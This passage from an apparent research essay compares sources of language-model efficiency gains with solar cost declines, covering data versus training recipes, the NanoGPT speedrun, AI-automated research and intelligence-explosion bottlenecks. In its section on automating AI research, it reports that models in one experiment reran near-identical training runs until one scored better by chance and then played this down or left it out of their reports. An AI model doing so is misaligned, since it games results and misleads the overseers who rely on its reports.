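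At about a third of that budget, they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data once each. Adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88 percent of the variance in scores, so a better recipe helped about equally whatever the training text. The gains overlapped more when measured in compute. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x gives 44x, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions reduced the compute needed by only about 15x over six years, or 1.57x a year.

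The experiment could not have detected the two largest changes in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and Patel and Han looked for the best split between model size and data for every combination. Their result therefore describes progress within the Transformer. It also doesn't show how small the individual steps were, because each new dataset combined many changes in how its makers gathered, cleaned and filtered web pages.

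The choice of test matters too. Training on The Pile, a collection that includes patents, computer code and legal opinions, gave much worse results than training on the older Reddit-based text. Patel and Han think this is because OLMES tests little of what a model learns from such documents. The ranking could easily be different on a programming test.

They also doubt that data quality matters as much for large models. A small model can learn only so much, so it gains a lot from careful selection, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. To keep leading models small and cheap to run, developers now train them on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule suggests. A strict filter would leave too little text for this. Many changes to the training recipe were meant to stop large runs from failing, so their benefit hardly shows in small ones. The experiment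 also leaves out reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models. Patel and Han credit reinforcement learning with much of the progress of the past two years.

### Better text or better use of it

Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best case that most "algorithmic" progress is really progress in data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often AI-written text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. This spending shows that developers value the data, but not how much compute it saves them.

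Gundlach (2026) is more sceptical in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. The researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched the smallest GPT-2 model on one test with fewer than 10 billion tokens of filtered educational text, whereas OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion. But OpenAI probably went through the same text about ten times, and a model learns less from each repetition. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, accounts for a factor of 2 to 4 of the reduction, and that the rest came from using text better.

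Repetition probably doesn't explain Patel and Han's factor of 12, though. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations needs about 6 billion tokens, fewer than their oldest collection contains. A more serious possibility is that the newer text resembles the test questions more closely, in which case the factor would be smaller for other uses.

### Five kinds of progress

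Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sorts progress into five kinds:

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | mixture-of-experts models, better rules for adjusting parameters | perhaps 10x since 2018, apart from the Transformer |
| Longer inputs | attention layers that need less memory | probably very important, no figure |
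| Engineering for particular hardware | faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | up to about 20x over a crude first version |
| Data | expert-written examples, filtering, synthetic text | no overall figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | reasoning, images, use of tools | none |

Byrnes gets the 10x for learning algorithms by roughly multiplying 3x for mixture-of-experts models, a little under 1.5x for five refinements that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2x for methods they left out. Over eight years, this is about 30 percent a year. He says he has never trained a language model. An earlier version of his post put the figure at 3x to 5x, and he raised it after commenters listed methods he had missed, so it could well rise again.

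His argument about engineering is more convincing, because it depends less on guesses. A chip can't do more than 100 percent of the calculations it is capable of, and a number can't take up less than one bit. Engineers can make a crude program many times faster, but they can't keep doing so for decades on the same hardware. According to one commenter's list, a large training run in 2019 used 30 percent of its chips' capacity. Later runs used 46 percent in 2022, a high of 55 percent in 2024, and 39 percent in 2025. Engineers did a lot of work in those years, mostly to keep ever larger groups of chips as busy as smaller ones had been.

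### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

Karpathy's nanochat project is an example of how these gains combine. OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with three hours of training on eight chips, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

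Byrnes suggests how the total might break down. The factors are his guesses, and the log shares follow from them:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Engineering optimisations | 2.5 | 14% |

The factors multiply to exactly 600 because Byrnes chose them to show that his account could fit the known total, so the match is not evidence for them. The hardware figure may be too low. Gundlach compares the rental price and peak speed of the chips involved and finds an 11-fold improvement between 2019 and 2024 alone. With that figure, everything else would account for a factor of about 55 instead of 100.

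Either way, the cost of matching GPT-2 halved about six times for reasons other than cheaper hardware. Both models are Transformers, so this is a large gain within one architecture, and it doesn't depend on extrapolation. The main limitation is that GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, so the gain for a leading model could be quite different.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented series of small improvements comes from a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in the least time, using a fixed collection of web text and eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change almost anything except the text, so the gains can't come from better data. The baseline run, in May 2024, took 45 minutes.

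By April 2026 the contest had produced 82 records and a 33-fold speed-up, according to a July study by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The record then fell to 39.9 seconds. In October, Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reported cutting it to 6.7 seconds in a single step. The total speed-up is therefore about 400-fold, ignoring small changes in the timing rules:

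| Period | Record at the end | Speed-up | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to mid-January 2025 (records 1–19) | 3.14 minutes | 14x | 44% |
| To April 2026 (records 20–82) | about 82 seconds | 2.3x | 14% |
| To October 2026, before Brunborg's record | 39.9 seconds | 2.1x | 12% |
| Brunborg's record | 6.7 seconds | 6.0x | 30% |

Early progress was fast and fairly uneven. Five of the first 19 records each cut the time by 21 to 32 percent and together account for nearly half of the 33-fold speed-up on a log scale. The largest cut came from several changes to the architecture made together. Another came from FlexAttention, a newly released software tool that let the model skip unnecessary comparisons between tokens.

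Contestants were mostly catching up with published research at this stage. An April study by METR (2026), which classified the first 77 records with the help of an AI model, found only one truly new idea among the first 20, the Muon rule for adjusting parameters, which developers of much larger models later adopted. About a third of the later records rested on new ideas. Across all 77 records, methods taken directly from elsewhere gave a speed-up of 6.7x, adapted methods 3.0x and new ones 1.6x. Shallow and moderately difficult changes accounted for about 21x of the 31x speed-up to that point, and deeper ideas contributed only a further factor of about 1.5.

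From record 20 to record 82, no step cut the time by more than 8 percent, and the average was about 1.3 percent. Among the steps Brunborg lists, a smaller batch size saved 2.0 percent, a newer version of PyTorch 2.4 percent, and removing part of the first layer 0.5 percent. Progress was uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) reports that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth within three months.

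METR estimates that each 1 percent improvement took contributors about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, and that the hours needed hardly changed while the training time halved. This is surprising because small improvements normally become harder to find. The figure relies on two contributors' memories and an AI model's estimates for everyone else, and it doesn't count the work of the researchers whose published ideas the contributors used.

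The speedrun's history includes both small steps and a large one. Dozens of small improvements roughly halved the time twice, and in April 2026 the contest looked like a good example of gradual progress, at least since its early months. Brunborg's method then cut the time sixfold, saving more time than all the other records since the start of 2025 combined. The method looks up hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens, so the model doesn't rely only on what the network has learned.

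Brunborg's step may matter less outside the contest. A model that trains for less than a minute has little time to learn common phrases, so looking them up presumably helps it far more than it would help a large model. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the earlier records. Jordan accepts that some of the methods probably won't scale, but reports that the October 2024 version matched the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters) 2.5 times more cheaply than Karpathy's version of that year. By then, the contest had sped up training at the original small size by a factor of about 3.5, so most of the gain carried over to a model twelve times larger.

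Gundlach also finds that nearly all of the speed-up to early 2026 came from doing fewer calculations. Using the chips better contributed only about 1.1x, partly because Karpathy's starting version was already well engineered. The ceilings Byrnes describes for hardware-specific work therefore matter little for this part of the record.

### Limits, borrowed gains and double counting

Progress from better data may run out. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and they describe this selection as using up a finite stock. A stricter filter raises the average quality but leaves less text, so at some point developers have to repeat text or accept worse pages. Synthetic text could extend the supply, but Patel and Han didn't test how well it works, and they consider this one of the main open questions.

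Some of the measured savings also depend on larger models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of an older model, BERT, with about 3 percent of the training compute. Estimates of such gains, in this case more than thirtyfold, usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. With that compute included, the first DistilBERT took about 103 percent of BERT's compute. Distillation lets anyone who already has the large model reproduce existing abilities with less compute, but it doesn't let a developer at the frontier reach new ones with the same compute.

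Engineering gains are easy to count twice. Byrnes imagines a company whose training runs use 60 percent of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40 percent until engineers bring it back to 60. The company could reasonably call this a 1.5x improvement. But anyone who multiplies that by the growth in the number of chips will overstate the total gain, because utilisation has only returned to its original level. Similarly, when a new chip supports faster, less precise arithmetic and engineers adapt training to use it, the gain can be counted under both hardware and algorithms.

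Byrnes suspects that double counting explains much of Amodei's figure of 4x a year. Over seven years, that rate would come to about 16,000-fold. Applying it to all seven years is somewhat unfair to Amodei, who offers 4x as a guess about the current rate and says that progress has probably sped up. He also notes that an older estimate of 1.68x left out hardware, which suggests that the 4x may include it. If it does, and hardware improves by 30 percent a year, the figure Byrnes uses, everything else would account for about 3x a year.

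### How uncertain the rates are

These estimates differ so much that a few years of compounding gives completely different histories:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain if it lasted six years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, public recipes and data | 1.57x | 15x |
| Gundlach, speedrun and earlier GPT-2 work | 1.61x | 17x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | about 3x | about 700x |
| Amodei's guess for 2025 | about 4x | about 4,000x |
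| Epoch AI's best guess for 2026 | about 10x | 1,000,000x |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The two lowest come from small models and leave out reinforcement learning, while Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review includes all training. Even so, his 80 percent range for the current rate runs from 2x to 50x a year, and he says his guess might change from one day to the next.

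Ho attributes the uncertainty mainly to a lack of data. Companies seldom publish how much compute they used, especially for reinforcement learning, and models soon get nearly perfect scores on most tests, so it is hard to track progress on one test for long. A common method is to compare models with similar scores and see how quickly the compute behind them falls, but this often leaves only a handful of models, and in one case it gave a rate of 30,000x a year. Developers can also train models specifically for well-known tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

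Ho finds his own estimate of a 10x efficiency gain per year hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer one would be nearly a million times more efficient, although their architectures are not that different. He thinks scale-dependent innovations and better data both contributed. Models kept improving over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which suggests that data helped, but he isn't sure that the two explanations together are enough.

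## Solar and deep learning measured by the same tests

Solar modules have become more than a thousand times cheaper in fifty years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality fell more than 3,000-fold in about eleven years. Neither their study nor Kavlak and colleagues' breakdown of solar module costs covers both technologies, so a comparison has to put the separate results on a common scale. Log shares are the obvious choice.

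### Log shares for solar

Kavlak and colleagues divided the savings in dollars and did not calculate log shares, but these follow from their figures. The cost of a module fell from $29.07 to $4.08 per watt between 1980 and 2001, and to $1.08 by 2012:

ln(29.07/4.08) = 1.96

ln(4.08/1.08) = 1.33

On a log scale, the first period accounts for 60 percent of the decline and the second for 40 percent. Within each period, their method gives a variable the same share of the logarithmic decline as of the dollar saving, so only the weights of the two periods change. For efficiency, the calculation is:

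(0.60 × 23.8%) + (0.40 × 11.7%) = 19%

Efficiency's contribution to the cost decline can also be checked directly, because the whole cost of a module is divided by efficiency. Efficiency rose from 8 to 15.2 percent, and ln(15.2/8) is 19.5 percent of the total logarithmic decline of 3.29.

| Solar modules, 1980–2012 | Log share | Language models, 2012–2023 | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 19% | LSTM to Transformer | 72% |
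| Non-silicon materials | 19% | Chinchilla correction | 16% |
| Plant size | 19% | All scale-invariant changes | 12% |
| Wafer area | 13% | | |
| Silicon usage | 12% | | |
| Silicon price | 12% | | |
| Yield | 7% | | |
| Factory cost at a given size | −1% | | |

The three largest solar variables together contributed less than the Transformer did alone. The real difference is probably greater, because each cost variable combines the effects of many inventions. The wire saw, the only solar invention with its own estimate, accounts for about 6 percent.

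A large invention that improved several variables at once could still be hidden in the solar figures. But to match the Transformer's share, it would have had to cut module costs by more than a factor of ten alone, whereas the wire saw cut them by less than a fifth.

Both shares are uncertain. Plant size could account for 10 to 30 percent of the solar decline, depending on how strongly it affects costs, or about 40 percent if Nemet's much higher estimate is right for the years before 2001. The Transformer's share falls to 42 percent if its advantage stopped growing near the end of the measured range. Under the least favourable assumptions for each, the largest causes in solar and deep learning are almost equal in size. They still differ in kind, since factories grew over decades and the Transformer replaced one architecture with another.

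### Moving the start date

The solar and AI records begin at different stages of their technologies' development. By 1980, silicon cells had powered satellites for more than twenty years. The AI record begins with the LSTM, so it includes a change of architecture, while the solar record has no comparable change.

If the solar record started earlier, it would also include a switch between technologies. Before silicon, photovoltaic cells used selenium and converted at most about 1 percent of sunlight, while the silicon cell that Bell Laboratories demonstrated in 1954 converted about 6 percent. If both cells cost the same per square centimetre, the switch cut the cost per watt by 2.6 halvings, perhaps a fifth of all the halvings between selenium and today's modules. The relative costs are uncertain, but starting in 1980 clearly favours the small-steps view.

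Starting the AI record in 2017 leaves out the Transformer's arrival, but not necessarily its effects. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 levels of compute. Their figures imply a factor of about 1,700 at 2023 levels, before adding mixture-of-experts models. The Transformer, which already existed in 2017, therefore gained a further factor of about 22 over the LSTM just because training runs grew.

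A 2017 Transformer is the fairer counterpart to a 1980 silicon module. Compared with that Transformer, the changes in the reconstruction improved efficiency only about tenfold. On a log scale, the Chinchilla correction accounts for 57 percent of this improvement, mixture-of-experts models for 30 percent, and four smaller refinements for the rest. The gains are still concentrated in two changes, but none of the six replaced the Transformer.

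This list is also incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates of up to 3x for better training data and 1.68x for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. They left both out of their total as too uncertain. Adding them brings the gain to about 50x and spreads it more evenly:

| Record | Total gain | Halvings | Largest cause | Its log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, 1980–2012 | 27x | 4.7 | efficiency, other materials and plant size, about equal | 19% each |
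| Language models, from the LSTM to 2023 | 3,360x | 11.7 | Transformer | 72% |
| Language models, from the 2017 Transformer | about 10x | 3.3 | Chinchilla correction | 57% |
| The same, with data and tokenizers | about 50x | 5.6 | Chinchilla correction | 34% |

Deep learning therefore looks much more like solar when measured from 2017 than from 2012. With Patel and Han's higher estimate for data, the largest share would go to data, which combines many improvements.

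The amount of compute matters as much as the start date. For training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain over the LSTM of about 76x, including gains from data and tokenizers. The move to the Transformer contributed a factor of roughly 6, or 41 percent of the total on a log scale. A researcher who trained only small models would have seen much more gradual progress.

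### How separate gains combine

The solar cost equation divides the whole cost by efficiency and yield, so their gains multiply. From 1980 to 2012, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.9 and yield by 1.27, together cutting the cost per watt by a factor of 2.4. Most other variables affect only part of the cost. Halving the price of polysilicon would have made a module 19 percent cheaper in 1980 but only about 7 percent in 2012, because silicon had become a smaller part of the total. Savings on one component therefore leave less to save on it and make the other components a larger share of the cost.

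Solar improvements also interact physically. Thinner wafers saved silicon and helped raise efficiency, while larger wafers could lower the yield. The cost equation uses the values factories achieved, so it already includes these side effects.

Gains in AI overlap more than those in solar. Multiplying the separately measured gains, from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, gives a predicted improvement of 21.7x at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9x when they compared the two complete designs, which is about a third less than predicted on a log scale. Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the four refinements to the Transformer, which together gave 1.33x instead of the predicted 3.55x.

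However, the size of this overlap depends on how it is measured. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7x for the same refinements, much closer to the prediction. With that figure, the total gain would rise from 10x to 20x, and the refinements would supply about a third of it instead of an eighth.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* shows that training methods can overlap or depend on each other, so adding up their individual gains can misjudge their combined effect. In the study, AI agents tried to improve the parameter-adjustment rule in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The best agents retested their earlier changes after each new one and removed those that had stopped helping. One deleted two methods behind its previous record because a later change had made them useless. Another found pairs of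 changes that made training worse separately but better together.

### Growing inputs

Both trends relied on an input that grew exponentially, cumulative production for solar and training compute for AI. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or doubled about every six months. In their reconstruction, efficiency rose about 2.1-fold a year. So each time training compute doubled, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by about 30 percent, close to solar's long-run learning rate of 26 percent.

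The resemblance is weak evidence of a common cause. Sahal's derivation shows that any two exponential trends produce a constant learning rate, whether or not one drives the other. The comparison also uses different kinds of input, the industry's cumulative production for solar and the size of a single training run for AI.

A better test is how much of the cost decline a small producer would keep. By Kavlak and colleagues' equation, a factory a hundredth of the typical size in 2012 would have spent about 3.5 times as much per wafer on labour, power and equipment. Its modules would have cost about $2.02 per watt instead of $1.08. It would still have kept about four fifths of the cost halvings since 1980, mainly because it could buy cheap materials and make efficient cells.

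For AI, a training run with a hundredth of the 2023 compute would have had a total gain of about 750x instead of 3,360x, which is also about four fifths as many halvings. Over this range, dependence on scale is similar in the two fields, but AI training runs vary far more in size. At 10¹⁶ operations, about a millionth of the 2023 compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20x, which they note is less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years.

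If growth stopped, both industries would keep what they had learned. Solar firms would still have their large factories, and AI developers could still train models at today's scale. New savings would come more slowly in both industries. In AI, the part of measured progress that comes from running the same methods at ever larger scale would stop.

### Watts and capabilities

The product that solar buyers want has hardly changed. Apart from differences in lifespan, a watt from a new panel does the same job as a watt from an old one. A buyer with enough space can make up for inefficient panels by installing more of them, so silicon's efficiency ceiling does little to limit the price trend.

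Capabilities don't add up in the same way. Many copies of GPT-2 can't replace a model that solves problems GPT-2 can't. If an old training method levels off below some standard, no amount of compute will bring it there, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute-equivalent gain is then undefined. A log share therefore can't be calculated for a new method that reaches the standard, though improvements of this kind may be the most important.

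Loss on a fixed text is useful for measuring efficiency because it is the closest thing in AI to a watt. But developers mostly use better methods to build more capable models, while panel buyers are happy to get the same watt for less money. Some methods are also hardly worth using until models are large. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that training on human feedback or reasoning would probably have been wasted on GPT-2 but became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. An efficiency record undervalues such methods, so it may understate how much of AI's progress came from new kinds of training.

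Researchers also know more about the limits of solar cells than about those of deep learning. The physical limit on a silicon cell's efficiency is about 29.4 percent, and a tandem cell can exceed it. Text prediction also has a limit, but estimates of the minimum loss range from about 1.7 to 2.0 for similar collections of web text.

This limit can't be used to work out how little compute a better method might need. Halving the loss that remains above the minimum takes about 1,700 times as much compute on the modern Transformer's curve (2 to the power of 1/0.093) and about 31,000 times as much on the LSTM's. No comparable calculation exists for the best possible architecture. People learn from far less data than language models do, so learning must be able to be much more efficient, but this doesn't show whether small changes to the Transformer could achieve that. A slowdown in AI would therefore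 be harder to interpret than one in silicon efficiency, where engineers know that they are near a limit and what could exceed it.

### What a smooth index can hide

People often judge AI progress by a single curve. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for example, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on more than 40 benchmarks. A steady rise in such an index is good evidence of continuing progress, but it can't show whether many improvements or a few produced it.

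Suppose that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and that researchers make one discovery whose efficiency gain grows with compute to the power of 0.33, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does. Effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, then grows by the same factor every year:

4.1^(1 + 0.33) = 6.5

If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, its graph will be a straight line as long as compute keeps growing. Hundreds of small discoveries at regular intervals could produce the same line. Combining many benchmarks smooths the curve further, because a method that mainly improves mathematics has a limited effect on the total.

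An uneven price curve can suggest a sudden change in a technology when there was none. The polysilicon shortage caused much of the stall in solar module prices before 2008, and its end caused much of the steep fall afterwards.

### Which steps AI can automate

AI systems that do AI research are well suited to making small changes that can be tested quickly and reliably, because they can try thousands and keep those that work. Patel and Han relay AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in training data were of this kind. An automated researcher could train models on different selections of text and see which performed best. If Greenblatt is right, progress in data could speed up considerably once AI does the work.

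*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an engineering example in which an AI system, TTT-Discover, improved a piece of chip code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. Its version was more than 15 percent better than the best human one. The engineers who set the task thought it used a strategy similar to that of the best human entries but executed it better.

Prime Intellect ran a larger test of the same ability. It gave 18 models, without internet access, a training recipe that needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss. The human record was 2,600. The best run, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 percent. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and most models found similar ideas. The best models were more careful about repeating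 experiments and distinguishing small improvements from chance.

The same two models did much worse on a task closer to invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave each 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new way of training a model after its initial text training. The benchmark was a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

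Newer models had probably seen the human method in training, but they didn't match it either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. Their result rests on a single human method, and Prime Intellect reports the best of several runs, so the percentages from the two experiments are only roughly comparable, though the contrast for Fable 5 is still striking.

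Reliable tests may explain part of it, because a small step is easy to automate only if the test is hard to cheat. In Owen and Bye's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then played this down or left it out of their reports. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average of eight runs, with random settings that the agent couldn't change, beat the target by a margin.

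*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar finding. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Everyday work inside AI companies lies between these extremes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human intervention, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

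| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Using agents costs up to $23,000 a day for one researcher, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Earlier OpenAI data, in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, showed that agents still did little high-level planning.

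Anthropic distinguishes incremental work from major paradigm shifts in almost the same way as the solar debate does. In June it said that its Claude models could handle the incremental work between such shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The boundary between what the models can and can't handle may soon move. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's research abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

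The speedup from automating small steps depends on their share of total progress. Suppose automation made small steps ten times faster and left the pace of large changes the same. If small steps supply 12 percent of progress on a log scale, as in the reconstruction to 2023, the total rate would roughly double (0.88 + 0.12 × 10 = 2.1). If they supply two thirds, the share that Patel and Han found for data, progress would be about seven times faster. The factor of ten is illustrative, and small improvements might also become harder to find.

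Small experiments can also miss the most valuable methods. The Chinchilla correction makes almost no difference at around 10²⁰ operations. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even do worse than existing ones until training runs become large, so an agent that discarded every idea that failed a small test would never find them. The opposite problem is common too. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

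### Data and compute as bottlenecks

If better data drove much of past progress, AI research could slow down when good data runs out. This is an objection to the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of new text need not stop progress, because better software needs less data as well as less compute, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

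Data quality is a more serious problem. So far, developers have mostly filtered human writing or paid experts to demonstrate what they know. Once AI is better than those experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is possible, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one and AI can spend longer on each example. This would take longer, but even if every step took 50 percent more time, progress would still accelerate as long as each step was faster than the one before.

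The same argument applies to what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the Transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. A new architecture would have no such material, so AI might be worse at using its own inventions than inherited ones. Thin-film solar firms faced a similar disadvantage in competing with silicon, which had many equipment suppliers. In both fields, a new technology has to overcome the support built up around the established one as well as work better.

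Forethought expects these data problems to slow an intelligence explosion by less than a factor of two. The argument that they wouldn't stop it depends on the handicap staying about the same at each stage, which is plausible but untested. If each new architecture were harder to learn than the last, the slowdown would grow.

Forethought treats compute as a more serious obstacle. Models of an intelligence explosion often use a number, r, for the returns to research. When total research effort doubles, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^r, and progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. If progress would be only half as fast with training compute held constant, r has to be halved. An estimate of 1.6 would then fall to 0.8, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

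Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, according to Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI. Ho thinks faster recent progress would raise the estimates and scale-dependent innovations would lower them, and he leans towards the view that compute is a strong bottleneck. Better data might partly relieve that bottleneck, especially if AI can create good training tasks without larger training runs. Whether r is above 1 therefore depends partly on how much progress comes from data, small refinements and scale-dependent methods. Uncertainty about those shares also makes AI's past hard to compare with solar's.
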